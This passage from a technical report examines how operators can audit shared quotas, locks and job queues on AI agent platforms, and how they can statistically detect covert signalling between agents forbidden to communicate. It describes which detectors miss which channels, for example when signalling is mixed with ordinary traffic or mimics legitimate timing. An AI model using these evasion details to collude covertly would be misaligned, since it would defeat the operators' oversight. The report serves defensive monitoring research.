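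Time may also pass between the altering event and the viewing event. In discussing noninterference, a mathematical definition of isolation between two processes, Gligor notes that a channel still exists when one process's input affects the other's output only after a delay. If a quota resets once a day, one agent can use it up in the morning and another can discover this in the evening. The operator must keep records long enough to connect the two events.

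### Which events are worth recording

Recording every event in the table would produce a large log, and some entries would be of little use. *Covert Channel Analysis* (Loepere, 1984), a memo to the developers of Multics, contrasts two examples. Programs rarely ask for space on a full disk, and one that finds the disk full tends not to ask again soon, so a long run of failed requests by one user would look suspicious. Page faults, which occur when a program needs data that is not in memory, happen constantly. Logging them all could make the system too slow to use, and the log would still not show which faults were part of a message.

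The rarer an event is in ordinary work, the stronger it is as evidence that a channel was used. An agent that retries a refused request produces the same run of failures that Loepere found suspicious, and in Lin's early system, waiting for a lock was about as routine as a page fault.

Brown (1987), in *Guidelines for Audit Log Mechanisms in Secure Computer Systems*, warns that a log can be so large that it is impossible to detect a violation. Recording only selected events makes the log smaller, but the National Computer Security Center points out that it is very hard to predict which events will matter, and an investigator cannot recover events that the system never recorded. Alternatively, the system can record everything and leave the selection for later. For quotas, locks and queues, a reasonable compromise is to keep every event for resources shared by agents that are not allowed to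 communicate, and only summaries for the rest.

The agents must not be able to change the log. The National Computer Security Center requires the trusted part of the system to protect the recording mechanism, the log and the switch that turns auditing on or off. Coding agents can run commands in their containers, so a log written inside the container would not meet this requirement, and the platform has to write the log from outside.

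Agents should not be able to read the telemetry freely. Gligor notes that code for monitoring performance and for auditing may contain variables that provide storage channels. If an agent can query how much of a shared quota is left, or how long the queue is, that query can serve as a viewing operation. The platform can log each query as a viewing event, or it can limit each agent to its own figures, although even these may reveal something about another agent's load.

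### What a one-second sample leaves out

Many monitoring systems take readings at regular intervals instead of recording events. Zheng and colleagues, for example, used one-second intervals. How much this sampling misses depends on what the system measures.

A memory reading shows only how much memory is in use at that instant. If a tool call takes up 500 megabytes for 50 milliseconds and then releases them, a monitor that takes one reading per second has a 5% chance of catching it, assuming the call's timing is unrelated to the monitor's. Processor time is a running total, so the monitor misses none of it but can calculate only the average since the previous reading. On a single processor, one burst of 200 milliseconds, four bursts of 50 milliseconds, and a program that steadily uses a fifth of the processor all produce a reading of 20%.

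Suppose that an audit trail records average processor use every second, and a sender keeps the processor busy for a 1 and idle for a 0. At a tenth of a bit per second, each bit lasts ten seconds, so at least nine readings fall entirely within it. The pattern is easy to see if little else is running. At ten bits per second, each reading is an average over ten bits, and the 1,024 possible ten-bit messages produce only 11 different readings. A reading of 50%, for example, means that five of the bits were 1s, but they could have been in any of 252 orders.

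Each bit is certain to contain at least one complete one-second average only if it lasts at least two seconds, which limits the channel to at most half a bit per second. One-second averages therefore suit the slowest channels that the 1985 guideline wanted systems to be able to audit, but lose the detail of faster ones, which can do more harm. The Secure Xenix file-table channel, at 47.63 bits per second, would put almost 48 bits into each average. An investigator might still notice unusually heavy use, but would not see the changes that carry the message.

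Sampling more often helps but produces more data. For 16 agents with five measurements each, one-second sampling over an eight-hour day produces 2.3 million values. Sampling every ten milliseconds produces 230 million and still averages away any change shorter than that. For a quota, lock or queue, recording each event as it happens is better, because the variable changes only when an agent or the platform does something.

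Timestamps in the audit trail must be precise enough to put the events in order. If one agent releases a lock at 10:00:05.2 and another tries to take it at 10:00:05.6, a log that drops fractions of a second gives both events the same time, so the investigator can't tell whether the attempt came before or after the release. If the two agents run on different machines, their clocks also have to agree.

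On some hardware, no event is practical to log. Gligor explains that in a computer with several processors, every instruction that uses memory holds a shared connection for at least one memory cycle. Each such instruction is a possible altering event, and a program executes far too many to record individually.

### From a container to a tool call

Telemetry that covers a whole container also cannot show how much each tool call contributed when several run at once. Suppose an agent runs a test suite and a file search at the same time, and the container's disk use rises by 600 megabytes in one second. The test suite may have written all 600 megabytes, or it may have written 700 while the search deleted 100 megabytes of temporary files. Because the telemetry records only the total, reading it more often will not help if both calls are active throughout.

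The National Computer Security Center asks for enough detail to trace an event to the person or process that caused it, or on whose behalf it happened. A container's record usually identifies the agent, which may be enough to suspect a pair of agents. But to judge whether an agent had a legitimate reason to use up the quota, the investigator must know what it was doing at the time, which requires connecting the change in quota use to a particular command.

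If the audit trail records when each tool call starts and finishes, the platform can attribute all resource use between those times to that call, provided the agent runs one call at a time and nothing else is running in the container. But a tool call can leave a program running after it returns. For example, an agent may start a web server in its twelfth call and run a short file search in its fifteenth. If the server fills the disk during the search, matching by time will wrongly attribute the disk use to the search.

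Giving each tool call its own control group would largely solve this. On Linux, a new process normally starts in its parent's control group, so the web server would stay in the twelfth call's group, and its resource use would count towards that call for as long as it ran. The platform could then attach the call's identifier to each quota, lock and queue event.

If agents store files through a shared service, such as a database or Git server, the operating system attributes the disk use to the server's process, which acts for all of them. Only the server can link that disk use to a particular agent's request, so it has to log the agent and the tool call itself.

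## Statistical tests for signalling in quota, lock and queue data

An operator with a complete audit trail can turn the records of a shared quota, lock or queue into a series of numbers and test it for signs of signalling. The series might be the times between successive attempts to take a lock, or the waiting times of successive jobs in a queue. The best-known tests come from research on the gaps between network packets and on conflicts between programs inside a processor. Their error rates were measured in those settings, so any claim about how well they work on agents is an inference.

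Each test also assumes something about innocent behaviour. A test that treats evenly spaced events as suspicious, for example, will flag any program that checks for new work every five seconds. The formulas can be computed on almost any series of numbers, so a test's value on an agent platform depends mostly on whether its assumption holds there.

### Regularity and similarity

Cabuk, Brodley and Shields (2004), in *IP Covert Timing Channels*, built a covert channel between Purdue and Georgetown universities and tried to detect it from timing alone. The sender and receiver divided time into equal intervals, and in each one the sender transmitted a packet for a 1 or nothing for a 0. With intervals of 0.06 seconds, the channel carried 16.7 bits per second, and about 98% of the characters arrived correctly. The gap between consecutive packets depended on the number of 0s between them, so it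 was always close to a whole number of intervals.

Their first test, regularity, measures whether the variability of the gaps stays constant. It splits the series into windows of equal size, calculates the standard deviation σ of the gaps in each window, and compares every window *i* with every later window *j*:

regularity = standard deviation of |σᵢ − σⱼ| / σᵢ over all pairs with *i* < *j*

A low score is suspicious because the test assumes that the mix of gaps between packets changes over time in innocent traffic but stays much the same when a sender keeps to one code. In samples of 2,000 packets, with 100 packets to a window, the covert channel scored 4.63 on average, compared with 34.32 for recorded web traffic and 16.46 for file transfers. But one sample of file transfers and one of UDP, a protocol that sends data without waiting for acknowledgements, scored about as low as the covert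 channel. Both protocols send data as fast as they can, which spaces the packets evenly.

The regularity score is also unstable because it divides by each window's standard deviation, σᵢ. *Detecting Covert Timing Channels* (Gianvecchio and Wang, 2007) found that the scores of legitimate traffic varied too widely for the test to be reliable. If one window happens to contain nearly identical gaps, its σᵢ is close to zero and the ratio becomes very large, so that window can dominate the result. This would be a serious problem for job queues, where jobs start at once whenever the queue is idle. A window containing only zero waits has a σᵢ of exactly zero, which leaves the score undefined.

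The second test, similarity, ignores the order of the gaps. It sorts them from shortest to longest, P₁, P₂ and so on, and calculates the relative difference between neighbours:

dᵢ = (Pᵢ₊₁ − Pᵢ) / Pᵢ

The score is the percentage of relative differences between neighbouring sorted gaps that fall below a small threshold ε. Suppose the gaps between an agent's attempts to take a lock, once sorted, are 2.00, 2.01, 4.00, 4.02 and 6.01 seconds. Dividing each increase by the smaller gap gives 0.005, 0.990, 0.005 and 0.495. With ε = 0.01, two of the four are below the threshold, so the score is 50%. A high score is suspicious if innocent gaps come in many different lengths, because a channel with a fixed interval uses only a few. With ε = 0.005, Cabuk and colleagues' channel scored about 40%, web traffic 11% and file transfers 8%.

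To automate the test, Cabuk and colleagues calculated scores for several values of ε and took a majority vote. They set the cut-offs using ten innocent samples of each type of traffic, then tested the detector on ten new ones. It caught every sample of the basic channel. Its false-positive rate was 10% at most of the cut-offs and 30% at one. A rate of 10% here means the detector flagged one sample in ten, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

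The similarity test did worse when ordinary traffic was mixed with the signalling. It still detected every covert sample at most of the cut-offs when a tenth of each sample was ordinary traffic, but when half was ordinary, it missed at least 86% of the covert samples at every cut-off. An agent that signals through a lock will usually also need that lock for its work, so its records are likely to be mixed.

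A platform's defences against timing channels can also break the test's assumption. Zhao and colleagues propose releasing agents' external requests in fixed time windows, so that an agent can't convey information by when it makes them. The gaps between released requests would then be multiples of the window length for every agent, even innocent ones, and the similarity test treats that pattern as covert. An operator who batches requests this way should test the times at which agents originally made them.

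### Entropy and corrected conditional entropy

If an agent's waits for a lock alternate between one second and ten, a test that considers only how often each value occurs can't distinguish them from the same waits in random order. Gianvecchio and Wang therefore separate tests of shape, which concern the distribution of values, from tests of regularity in a broad sense, which concern how values follow one another.

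The simplest test of shape in their comparison is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For every length *x*, it takes the share of gaps no longer than *x* in the sample, S₁(*x*), and the same share in a large body of legitimate traffic, S₂(*x*). The score is the biggest difference between them:

KS = max |S₁(*x*) − S₂(*x*)|

Legitimate web traffic scored 0.18 on average, and the channel that Cabuk and colleagues had invented scored 0.71. The test assumes that innocent samples resemble the reference traffic, so the reference must cover everything innocent users do.

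Gianvecchio and Wang's own tests use entropy, a measure of uncertainty:

H(X) = −Σ *p*(*x*) log₂ *p*(*x*)

If half the waits are short and half are long, the entropy is 1 bit. Conditional entropy measures how uncertain the next value is when one already has the previous ones:

H(Xₘ | X₁, …, Xₘ₋₁) = H(X₁, …, Xₘ) − H(X₁, …, Xₘ₋₁)

For waits that strictly alternate this is zero, because each wait determines the next. For waits in random order it is still 1 bit.

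The entropy test sorts the gaps into 65,536 bins, with widths chosen so that legitimate traffic falls into each bin equally often. A sample with a different distribution fills the bins unevenly, and its entropy drops. The entropy test therefore detects small changes anywhere in the distribution, while the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test responds only to the largest one.

Conditional entropy needs fewer bins, because the number of possible patterns grows quickly with their length. Gianvecchio and Wang use five. Even so, long patterns cause trouble. If a particular sequence of six gaps occurs only once in the data, whatever came after it looks perfectly predictable, and the conditional entropy falls towards zero even for random data. They correct for this by adding a penalty:

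CCE(*m*) = CE(*m*) + perc(*m*) · EN(1)

Here CE(*m*) is the estimated conditional entropy for patterns of length *m*, perc(*m*) is the share of those patterns that occur only once, and EN(1) is the entropy of single gaps. As *m* grows, the first term falls and the second rises. The score is the lowest total, which cannot exceed log₂ 5, or about 2.32.

A high corrected conditional entropy score suggests signalling only if innocent traffic has some memory, meaning that earlier gaps partly predict later ones. Web traffic scored 1.96 on average. Cabuk and colleagues' channel scored 2.22, close to the maximum, because the message bits determined each gap regardless of the previous one. An unusually low score can also suggest signalling, because it means the traffic is more predictable than innocent traffic.

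Gianvecchio and Wang ran each test on 100 samples of 2,000 packets from each channel. One channel was a version of Cabuk and colleagues' channel that switched its interval between 40, 60 and 80 milliseconds after every 100 packets. Another had gaps with nearly the same distribution as legitimate traffic. They also tested JitterBug, a keyboard device that leaks typed text by delaying keystrokes by up to 20 milliseconds. *An Entropy-Based Approach to Detecting Covert Timing Channels*, a longer version of the study, added a channel based on a statistical model of legitimate traffic. The table gives the true-positive rates, with the last column taken from the longer version.

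| Test | Switched intervals | Same distribution | JitterBug | Traffic model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 100% | 2% | 1% | 3% |
| Regularity | 49% | 4% | 2% | 2% |
| Entropy | 100% | 2% | 100% | 55% |
| Corrected conditional entropy | 100% | 100% | 4% | 95% |

No single test detected all four channels. The corrected conditional entropy test missed JitterBug because it sorts gaps into five wide bins, and a 20-millisecond delay rarely moves a gap into a different bin. The entropy test, which uses very narrow bins, detected every JitterBug sample, even though JitterBug lengthened the average gap only from 1.264 to 1.274 seconds.

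In the 2007 version, every test had a false-positive rate of 1%, largely because Gianvecchio and Wang set each cut-off to flag 1% of legitimate samples. The longer version is better evidence because they chose the cut-offs using one set of legitimate traffic and measured false positives on another. Those rates ranged from 0 to 3%, and were 1% or lower for the two entropy tests.

These rates are for one cut-off at a time. The two entropy tests caught the traffic-model channel on the opposite side from the others, with entropy that was too high and corrected conditional entropy that was too low. A detector for all four channels would therefore need an upper and a lower cut-off for each test. If each cut-off flagged a different 1% of innocent samples, the combined false-positive rate would be 4%.

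### How much data the entropy tests need

The longer study also used samples of 500 to 2,200 gaps. The entropy test detected the switched-interval channel with as few as 500 gaps, but detected JitterBug poorly with fewer than 1,600. Corrected conditional entropy needed about 700 gaps to work well on the two easier channels it could detect. On the traffic-model channel, its true-positive rate fell from 100% with the largest sample to 27% with the smallest.

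Web servers produce thousands of packets in a short time, but agents may use a shared lock much less often. At one lock event every ten seconds, 500 events take 83 minutes and 2,000 take more than five and a half hours. At 0.1 bits per second, nearly all of the 512-bit key in Millen's example would have leaked by the time the 500-event sample was complete. An eight-minute coding task yields only 48 events, so the operator would have to combine the records of about ten such tasks to reach 500. Combining them assumes that the same two agents, or at least the same two roles, keep sharing the lock.

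Combining tasks may also make estimates of the entropy rate inaccurate. Gianvecchio and Wang, who estimate this quantity, note that it is defined for processes whose statistical properties stay the same over time, and that estimates may be inaccurate when those properties change. An agent that reads files in the morning and runs test suites in the afternoon may well violate this condition.

A broader comparison suggests that unusual traffic is, on its own, a poor guide to covert channels. Iglesias Vázquez, Annessi and Zseby (2017), in *Analytic Study of Features for the Detection of Covert Timing Channels*, compared ten kinds of covert channel with real internet traffic. Some of the methods they tried use no examples of covert channels and rank traffic only by how unusual it is. Of these, the methods that looked for sparse regions of the data were useless. The best method, which used histograms,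 had a precision of only 28%, meaning that 28% of the connections it ranked as most suspicious contained a covert channel.

Decision trees, which learn rules from labelled examples, did much better. With all the available measurements, they caught 986 of 1,036 covert connections and wrongly flagged 41 of 30,000 innocent ones. On another set, which included two channel types absent from the training data, they caught 84%. With fewer measurements, the two new types accounted for 154 of about 240 misses. An operator could produce labelled examples by having test agents signal to each other, but a detector trained on them may be much weaker against a code missing from those examples.

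### CC-Hunter

*CC-Hunter* (Chen and Venkataramani, 2014) proposes a detector for timing channels inside processors. The detector counts conflicts, which occur when one program has to wait because another is using the same component. Conflicts are closer than network packets to what an agent platform records, because an agent waiting for a lock that another agent holds is also a conflict.

Counting conflicts should reveal a covert channel because a sender can't reliably delay the receiver without causing many of them. Chen and Venkataramani cite a channel based on memory load that took 131.5 seconds to send 64 bits on a real computer. They therefore look for repeated conflicts, whatever code the sender uses.

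They tested the idea on a simulated processor with four cores running at 2.5 gigahertz, each able to run two programs at once. At least three other processes were active alongside the sender and receiver. Two of their three channels used the memory bus, which connects the processor to its memory, and the circuits that divide whole numbers. In both, the sender causes contention for a 1 and leaves the component alone for a 0, so a message produces bursts of conflicts. CC-Hunter looks for these bursts as follows:

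1. It records a series of events that indicate conflict. For the divider, an event is a division that has to wait because another program is using the circuit. Divisions that go ahead at once don't count.
2. It divides time into short windows of length Δ*t* = α / (average event rate), where α is a constant chosen by experiment. On average, a window therefore contains α events. The windows were 40 microseconds long for the bus and 200 nanoseconds for the divider.
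3. It counts the events in each window and draws up a histogram of event density, which gives the number of windows with no events, with one event, with two, and so on.
4. It looks for a second cluster at the high-density end of the histogram. Reading from the left, the boundary is the first count that is less common than the one before it and no more common than the one after it. If there is no such dip, the boundary is where the curve flattens out.
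5. It calculates what share of the non-empty windows belong to the high-density cluster, and continues only if the share is above 0.5.
6. It checks whether the bursts recur. It takes the histograms for 512 successive time slices of a tenth of a second, or 51.2 seconds in all, converts each into a string of symbols, and groups similar strings with a standard clustering method called k-means. If histograms with significant bursts keep turning up, a covert channel may be in use.

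Bursts are lost if the counting window is very short or very long. The counts in a very short window look like those of a Poisson process, in which events happen independently at a constant rate. If the window is very long, busy and quiet periods average out.

The share in the fifth step is the burst ratio:

burst ratio = windows in the high-density cluster / all windows with at least one event

Chen and Venkataramani call this a likelihood ratio, although statisticians normally use that term for a comparison of how probable the data are under two hypotheses. They assume that bursts make up less than half of an innocent program's non-empty windows. In their experiments, ordinary programs stayed below 0.5 and the covert channels were above 0.9. They based the threshold on these observations, not on a theory of how innocent programs must behave.

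### Autocorrelation for channels that oscillate

The third channel used the cache, a small, fast memory that the programs shared. The sender replaced the receiver's data in one part of the cache to send a 1 and in another part to send a 0. Both bits caused conflicts, so no quiet periods separated the bursts. Instead, the sender and receiver repeatedly displaced each other's data in alternation.

Chen and Venkataramani detect this cycle with autocorrelation, which measures how closely a series matches a copy of itself shifted by *p* steps:

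r(*p*) = Σᵢ₌₁ⁿ⁻ᵖ (Xᵢ − X̄)(Xᵢ₊ₚ − X̄) / Σᵢ₌₁ⁿ (Xᵢ − X̄)²

Suppose a shared disk quota has 30 megabytes free at one reading and none at the next, and keeps alternating for 100 readings. The mean is 15 megabytes. Shifting the series by one reading pairs each 30 with a 0, so the autocorrelation r(1) is −0.99. A shift of two readings pairs equal values, so r(2) is 0.98. A signalling cycle produces high autocorrelation peaks at regular shifts, and the test assumes that innocent use does not.

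For the cache channel, each entry in the series recorded which program had displaced the other's data. Its autocorrelation peaked at 0.893 for a shift of 533 events, close to the 512 cache sections the channel used.

### Results and exclusions

Chen and Venkataramani ran all three channels at speeds from 0.1 to 1,000 bits per second. The burst ratio for the bus and the divider stayed above 0.9 even at the slowest speed. It also did so for 256 random 64-bit messages, so detection did not depend on the message being readable. The cache channel was harder to detect at 0.1 bits per second, because a slow channel produces a short flurry of conflicts followed by a long pause. Its autocorrelation showed only a weak cycle until Chen and Venkataramani shortened the observation period to between a quarter and three-quarters of a time slice.

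A test for false alarms used 128 pairs of standard benchmark programs, chosen because they were likely to interfere with each other. None triggered an alarm, but some came close. Pairs of mail servers had a second cluster of windows with five to eight bus conflicts each, but the burst ratio was below 0.5. Pairs of web servers showed a brief cycle in their autocorrelation.

No false alarms in 128 trials is a good result, but the true rate could still be as high as about 2.3%, the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval. At that rate, the 119 innocent pairs in the earlier example of 16 agents would produce nearly three false alarms. The mail servers are probably a better guide to agents than the other benchmarks, since they create, extend and delete many small files in a shared directory, and they were the programs that produced bursts.

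Chen and Venkataramani exclude software channels from CC-Hunter, giving file locks and data objects as examples. They also exclude network channels, side channels, single-step leaks, and elaborate combinations of timing and storage channels. Their experiments therefore provide no direct evidence about the quotas, locks and queues of an agent platform. The burst ratio can still be calculated for these resources, because it needs only a list of events and their times.

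### A lock-wait series worked through

As a hypothetical example, suppose agents A and B are not allowed to communicate but share a lock, and the platform logs each time B tries to take the lock and fails because A holds it. The operator divides the log into 1,000 ten-second windows and counts B's failed attempts in each.

| Failed attempts in the window | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
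| Number of windows | 800 | 38 | 10 | 2 | 20 | 60 | 50 | 20 |

Reading from the left, the first count that is rarer than the one before it and no more common than the one after it is three. The windows with four or more failures therefore form the high-density cluster, and there are 20 + 60 + 50 + 20 = 150 of them. Since 800 of the 1,000 windows are empty, the burst ratio is

150 / (1,000 − 800) = 0.75.

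This share is above the threshold of 0.5, so the series would go on to the recurrence check. If the empty windows were included, the share would be only 0.15, which is below the threshold.

The 884 failures are bunched together. They average 0.884 per window, and if they had occurred independently at that rate, about 413 windows would be empty and only about 13 would contain four or more.

But ordinary retries could also cause this bunching. If B's software retries every two seconds, it will fail about five times in each ten-second window for as long as A holds the lock. A test suite or a series of builds that held the lock for 25 minutes in total could account for all 150 windows. The ratio is also lower than the 0.9 that Chen and Venkataramani found for signalling, though there is no reason to expect their figures to apply to locks.

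The recurrence check is hard to apply here. In CC-Hunter, each 0.1-second time slice contains 2,500 windows for the bus, enough for a histogram. Here a single histogram of 1,000 windows takes nearly three hours to collect, and 512 of them would take 59 days. An operator would have to compare far fewer histograms, perhaps one per working session, so the evidence that the bursts recur would be weaker.

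### Choosing an indicator that involves both agents

The worked example is also weak because the number of failed attempts depends on how often B's software retries, as well as on how long A holds the lock. Two agents could be blocked for the same length of time and have different burst ratios.

Later research on caches found a similar weakness in indicators that one program can change by itself. Yao, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards a Better Indicator for Cache Timing Channels*, compared two indicators on a simulated four-core processor: cache misses, which occur when a program doesn't find its data in the cache, and cache occupancy, the amount of the cache each program holds. For each indicator, they measured how closely the sender's and receiver's series matched, on a scale from 0 to 1.

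With a simple channel, cache misses scored 0.79 and occupancy scored 1.0. When the two programs tried to hide their signalling, the score for misses fell to 0.4, while the score for occupancy changed by less than 0.01. Occupancy holds up better because one program gains cache space when the other loses it, so the record shows how the two affect each other. In an example with ordinary programs, gains and losses showed no such repeated pattern. The comparison covered only one type of channel and one way of hiding it, so it doesn't establish that occupancy can't be fooled.

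On an agent platform, the equivalent would be to count the seconds when A held the lock while B waited for it. For a quota, the operator could count only refusals that would not have happened without the other agent's use. Both measures require the detailed records of holder, requester and balance described earlier. They give the tests cleaner input, but the operator still can't tell from them whether A had a legitimate reason to hold the lock. Measuring how strongly one agent's behaviour depends on another's is a separate task from finding odd patterns in a single series.

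### Matching tests to resources

Quota, lock and queue data each seem to suit a different test, judging by how the tests work. Experiments on real platforms may well overturn these matches.

| Resource | Series to test | Test that seems to fit | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quota | Balance after each event | Autocorrelation | Builds that create and delete temporary files also produce cycles |
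| Lock | Seconds per window in which one agent blocks another | Burst ratio | Long test runs also produce bursts |
| Queue | Waits of successive jobs | Corrected conditional entropy, with the entropy test | Hundreds of jobs are necessary, and the reference data must match the current workload |

Autocorrelation suits a disk quota because the sender, as in Schiller's channel, alternately fills and frees the space. It is less useful for an allowance that agents can only use up, such as a daily limit on calls to a language model, because the balance only falls until the limit resets, and the main cycle in the data is the reset. Here the operator could apply the similarity test to the amounts that agents use or to the times between their requests, to check whether these take only a few distinct values.

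Autocorrelation will probably work poorly for locks. Suppose A holds the lock for ten seconds to send a 1 and leaves it free for ten seconds to send a 0. If the message is encrypted, the 1s and 0s come in no particular order, so the autocorrelation falls steadily from 1 to about zero as the shift grows to ten seconds, then stays near zero with no repeated peaks. The burst ratio does not require evenly spaced bursts. Iglesias Vázquez and colleagues found that their autocorrelation-based measure contributed little to detection in network traffic, and recommended discarding it.

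Job queues come closest to meeting the assumption behind corrected conditional entropy. A job that arrives just after another faces most of the same backlog, so successive waits should ordinarily be correlated. If a sender set the waits according to the bits of an encrypted message, they would be less correlated and the score would rise. But the sender controls only part of the backlog, so the score may rise much less than in Gianvecchio and Wang's experiments, where the sender set each gap directly.

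The platform's settings also affect wait times. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) notes that batching requests makes their response times depend on one another. If an operator collected reference data before turning on batching, innocent agents' entropy scores could cross the cut-off as soon as batching begins.

### Tests on agents in 2025 and 2026

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to apply these tests to quotas, locks or job queues in containers or clouds. The nearest work is on agents' behaviour and external communications. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (Ghanem, 2026) presents a detector for agents that belong to different organisations, none of which can see inside the others' models. The detector combines several of the ideas above, including tests for changes in distribution and for patterns in timing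 and tool calls, with estimates of how much information the agents' behaviour shares. Ghanem also derives a bit rate below which such a detector does no better than chance.

*An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (2026) covers what agents send out of a system, not the resources they share inside it. Zhao and colleagues want any channels that remain in AgenticOS to be slow enough to model and monitor. The tests in this section are candidates for that monitoring, but someone would first have to measure how they behave on ordinary agent workloads.

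Ghanem sets the detector to a fixed false-positive budget, and an operator could do the same with a burst ratio or an entropy score. Published cut-offs, such as 0.5 for the burst ratio or 2.18 for corrected conditional entropy, depend on the programs and traffic that produced them. The operator would need to run agents that share the resource but have nothing confidential to pass on, use half of the resulting records to choose a cut-off, and count the false alarms in the other half. The operator would have reason to repeat the measurement after changing the model behind the agents, the retry interval or the number of agents.

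## The bursty load that AI agents produce without signalling

To choose a cut-off for any of these tests, an operator needs to know how agents use resources when they aren't signalling. Researchers published such measurements in 2025 and 2026, mostly to help companies run agents and language models more cheaply. They weren't looking for covert channels, so they measured memory, processor time and requests to language models in far more detail than locks or quotas.

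### Coding agents on one machine

The measurements closest to an operator's own telemetry come from AgentCgroup, which appeared in February 2026. Zheng and colleagues ran Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on software problems from SWE-rebench. Of the 144 runs, 111 used GLM-4.7-Flash, a language model running on the same machine as the agent, and 33 used Claude Haiku 4.5, which runs on Anthropic's servers. All 33 Haiku tasks were also run with GLM. Each run had its own container, with no resource limits, on a 24-core computer with 128 gigabytes of memory.

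The agent program used a steady 185 megabytes of memory, approximately. Tool calls such as test runs and software installations raised memory use to between 500 megabytes and 2 gigabytes, in bursts of one to two seconds. In the most extreme run, memory use averaged 264 megabytes and peaked at 4,060 megabytes, or 15.4 times the average.

Zheng and colleagues then measured what share of memory bursts over 300 megabytes happened during tool calls. With Haiku, tool calls took up 28.5% of the time and contained 98.5% of the bursts. With GLM, they took up 35.8% of the time but contained only 67.3% of the bursts. Processor bursts were less concentrated in tool calls, which contained 55.3% of them for Haiku and 30.2% for GLM. Since GLM's tool calls took up 35.8% of the time, its processor bursts were slightly less frequent during tool calls than outside them. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to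 the model itself, which kept the processor busy between calls.

Agents also often repeated test commands. Zheng and colleagues counted a retry loop whenever an agent ran the same test command in three or more consecutive calls to Bash, the tool for running commands. They found such loops in 85% of the Haiku runs and 97% of the GLM runs, and the longest had 56 repeats. The definition covers only Bash calls, so an agent could have edited its code with another tool between test runs. Many of these loops are probably the normal cycle of changing a program and testing it again.

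Load varied between runs of the same task. Three runs of one task took 402, 222 and 259 seconds and produced three different solutions. Three runs are weak evidence of how much runs vary in general. The differences between tasks were much larger, with peak memory ranging from 197 megabytes to 4 gigabytes.

Zheng and colleagues compare agents with three older kinds of cloud work, using figures from earlier studies. Serverless functions are short programs that run on request, microservices are small programs that run continuously as parts of a larger application, and batch jobs process a large amount of data in a single run.

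| | Serverless functions | Microservices | Batch jobs | Coding agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | 0.1 to 2 seconds | Continuous | Minutes to hours | 5 to 11 minutes |
| Peak memory divided by average | About 1.5 | 2 to 3 | About 1 | Up to 15.4 |
| Pattern of use | Flat | Steady, with a daily cycle | Stable rise | Bursts separated by quiet periods |
| Repeating the same work | Same behaviour | Mostly the same | Same behaviour | Run times differed by a factor of 1.8 |

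The memory comparison exaggerates the difference because it compares the most extreme agent run with typical figures for the other workloads. *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (2026) reports that coding agents' peak memory use was only two to four times their average. For agents that searched documents or the web, the peak was within 1% of the average, because one container stayed in memory and served every request. An operator whose agents mostly look things up may therefore see few memory bursts.

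The load also depends heavily on the agent framework, the program that turns a model's output into tool calls. *AgentLens* (Hong, 2026) ran ten frameworks on the same 11 coding tasks. Processor use again came in short bursts during tool calls, but memory often stayed high between them, whereas in AgentCgroup it fell back within seconds. The choice of framework explained 53% of the variation in peak memory, and the choice of task only 4%. A typical run had 181.5 errors with SWE-agent and 118 with MetaGPT, but fewer than ten with most other frameworks. Zheng and colleagues measured a single framework, so their retry figures may be far too high or too low for others.

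### Rate limits, schedules and parallel agents

Agents that share a quota on requests to a language model can hit it without intending to signal. *HiveMind* (Agyemang, Kponyo et al., 2026) describes 11 Claude Code agents that shared one account key. Three failed after dropped connections or a server error. The other eight finished, apparently because their requests happened to be spread out in time.

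When several agents hit a rate limit together and retry independently, their retries can arrive together and exceed the limit again, a problem known as a "thundering herd". In simulations with ten or more uncoordinated agents, Agyemang and colleagues saw 72% to 100% of the agents fail. The simulated agents gave up at the first error they couldn't recover from, so real agents that keep trying would presumably leave fewer failures and more repeated requests in the log. Ten agents using a model on a local server had no failures because the server queued excess requests. The same demand can therefore appear as refused requests on one platform and longer waits on another.

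Programs often avoid retrying in step by waiting longer after each failure and adding a random delay. *ContinuityBench* (2026), a test of switching conversations between model providers, adopted this method after retries at fixed intervals had caused a surge of requests. The wait in seconds is

wait = min(30, 2ᵃ + *u*),

where *a* is 0 for the first wait, 1 for the second and so on, and *u* is a random number between 0 and 1. The first wait is between one and two seconds, and the fifth is between 16 and 17. From the sixth onwards, 2ᵃ is at least 32, so the wait is always exactly 30 seconds and the random part has no effect. A program that keeps failing will end up making attempts at nearly equal intervals.

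Scheduled work also produces regular patterns without any signalling. *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), by a different group from the one behind AgentCgroup, analysed 11.7 million requests from two weeks on a commercial agent platform. About 36% of tasks started automatically instead of at a user's request. Half of the automated tasks that recurred belonged to groups that typically repeated every five and a half minutes or less. If such a task needs a shared lock, the lock will be busy at regular intervals all day.

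Agents can also demand resources at the same moment because they started together. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which one agent splits a job into independent parts, starts a subagent on each part at once, and waits for them all to finish. *Glite ARF* (2026), which presents a framework for research with coding agents, reports up to twelve sessions running at once on just one Mac with 48 gigabytes of memory.

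Tasks that a workflow diagram shows as parallel may not run in parallel. Zheng, Jiang and colleagues examined pairs of model requests that branched from the same earlier request and found that only 0.225% of the pairs overlapped in time. Among pairs that started within two seconds of each other, 1.35% overlapped. Contention between subagents may therefore be rarer than the diagram suggests, although the study timed requests to the model, not the tool calls between them, which could overlap more often.

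Agents with the same model and similar instructions may also act alike without communicating. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (Chang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied 373,678 searches made by a commercial search agent. About 27% of the distinct queries occurred more than once, and these repeated queries accounted for 67.3% of searches. A shared model could explain part of this repetition, but users may have asked about the same things. The three AgentCgroup runs that solved one task in three ways suggest that a shared model and task do not fully determine an agent's steps.

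The general order of work seems more predictable. In *Agentic AI Workload Characterization*, Yuan, Nayak and colleagues (2026) found on five benchmarks that agents mostly read and explore at first, and run commands and write files later. Two agents that start together could therefore reach their test runs, and any lock the tests need, at about the same time. This is an inference, since none of these studies recorded when different agents needed the same lock.

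### Bursts in requests to language models

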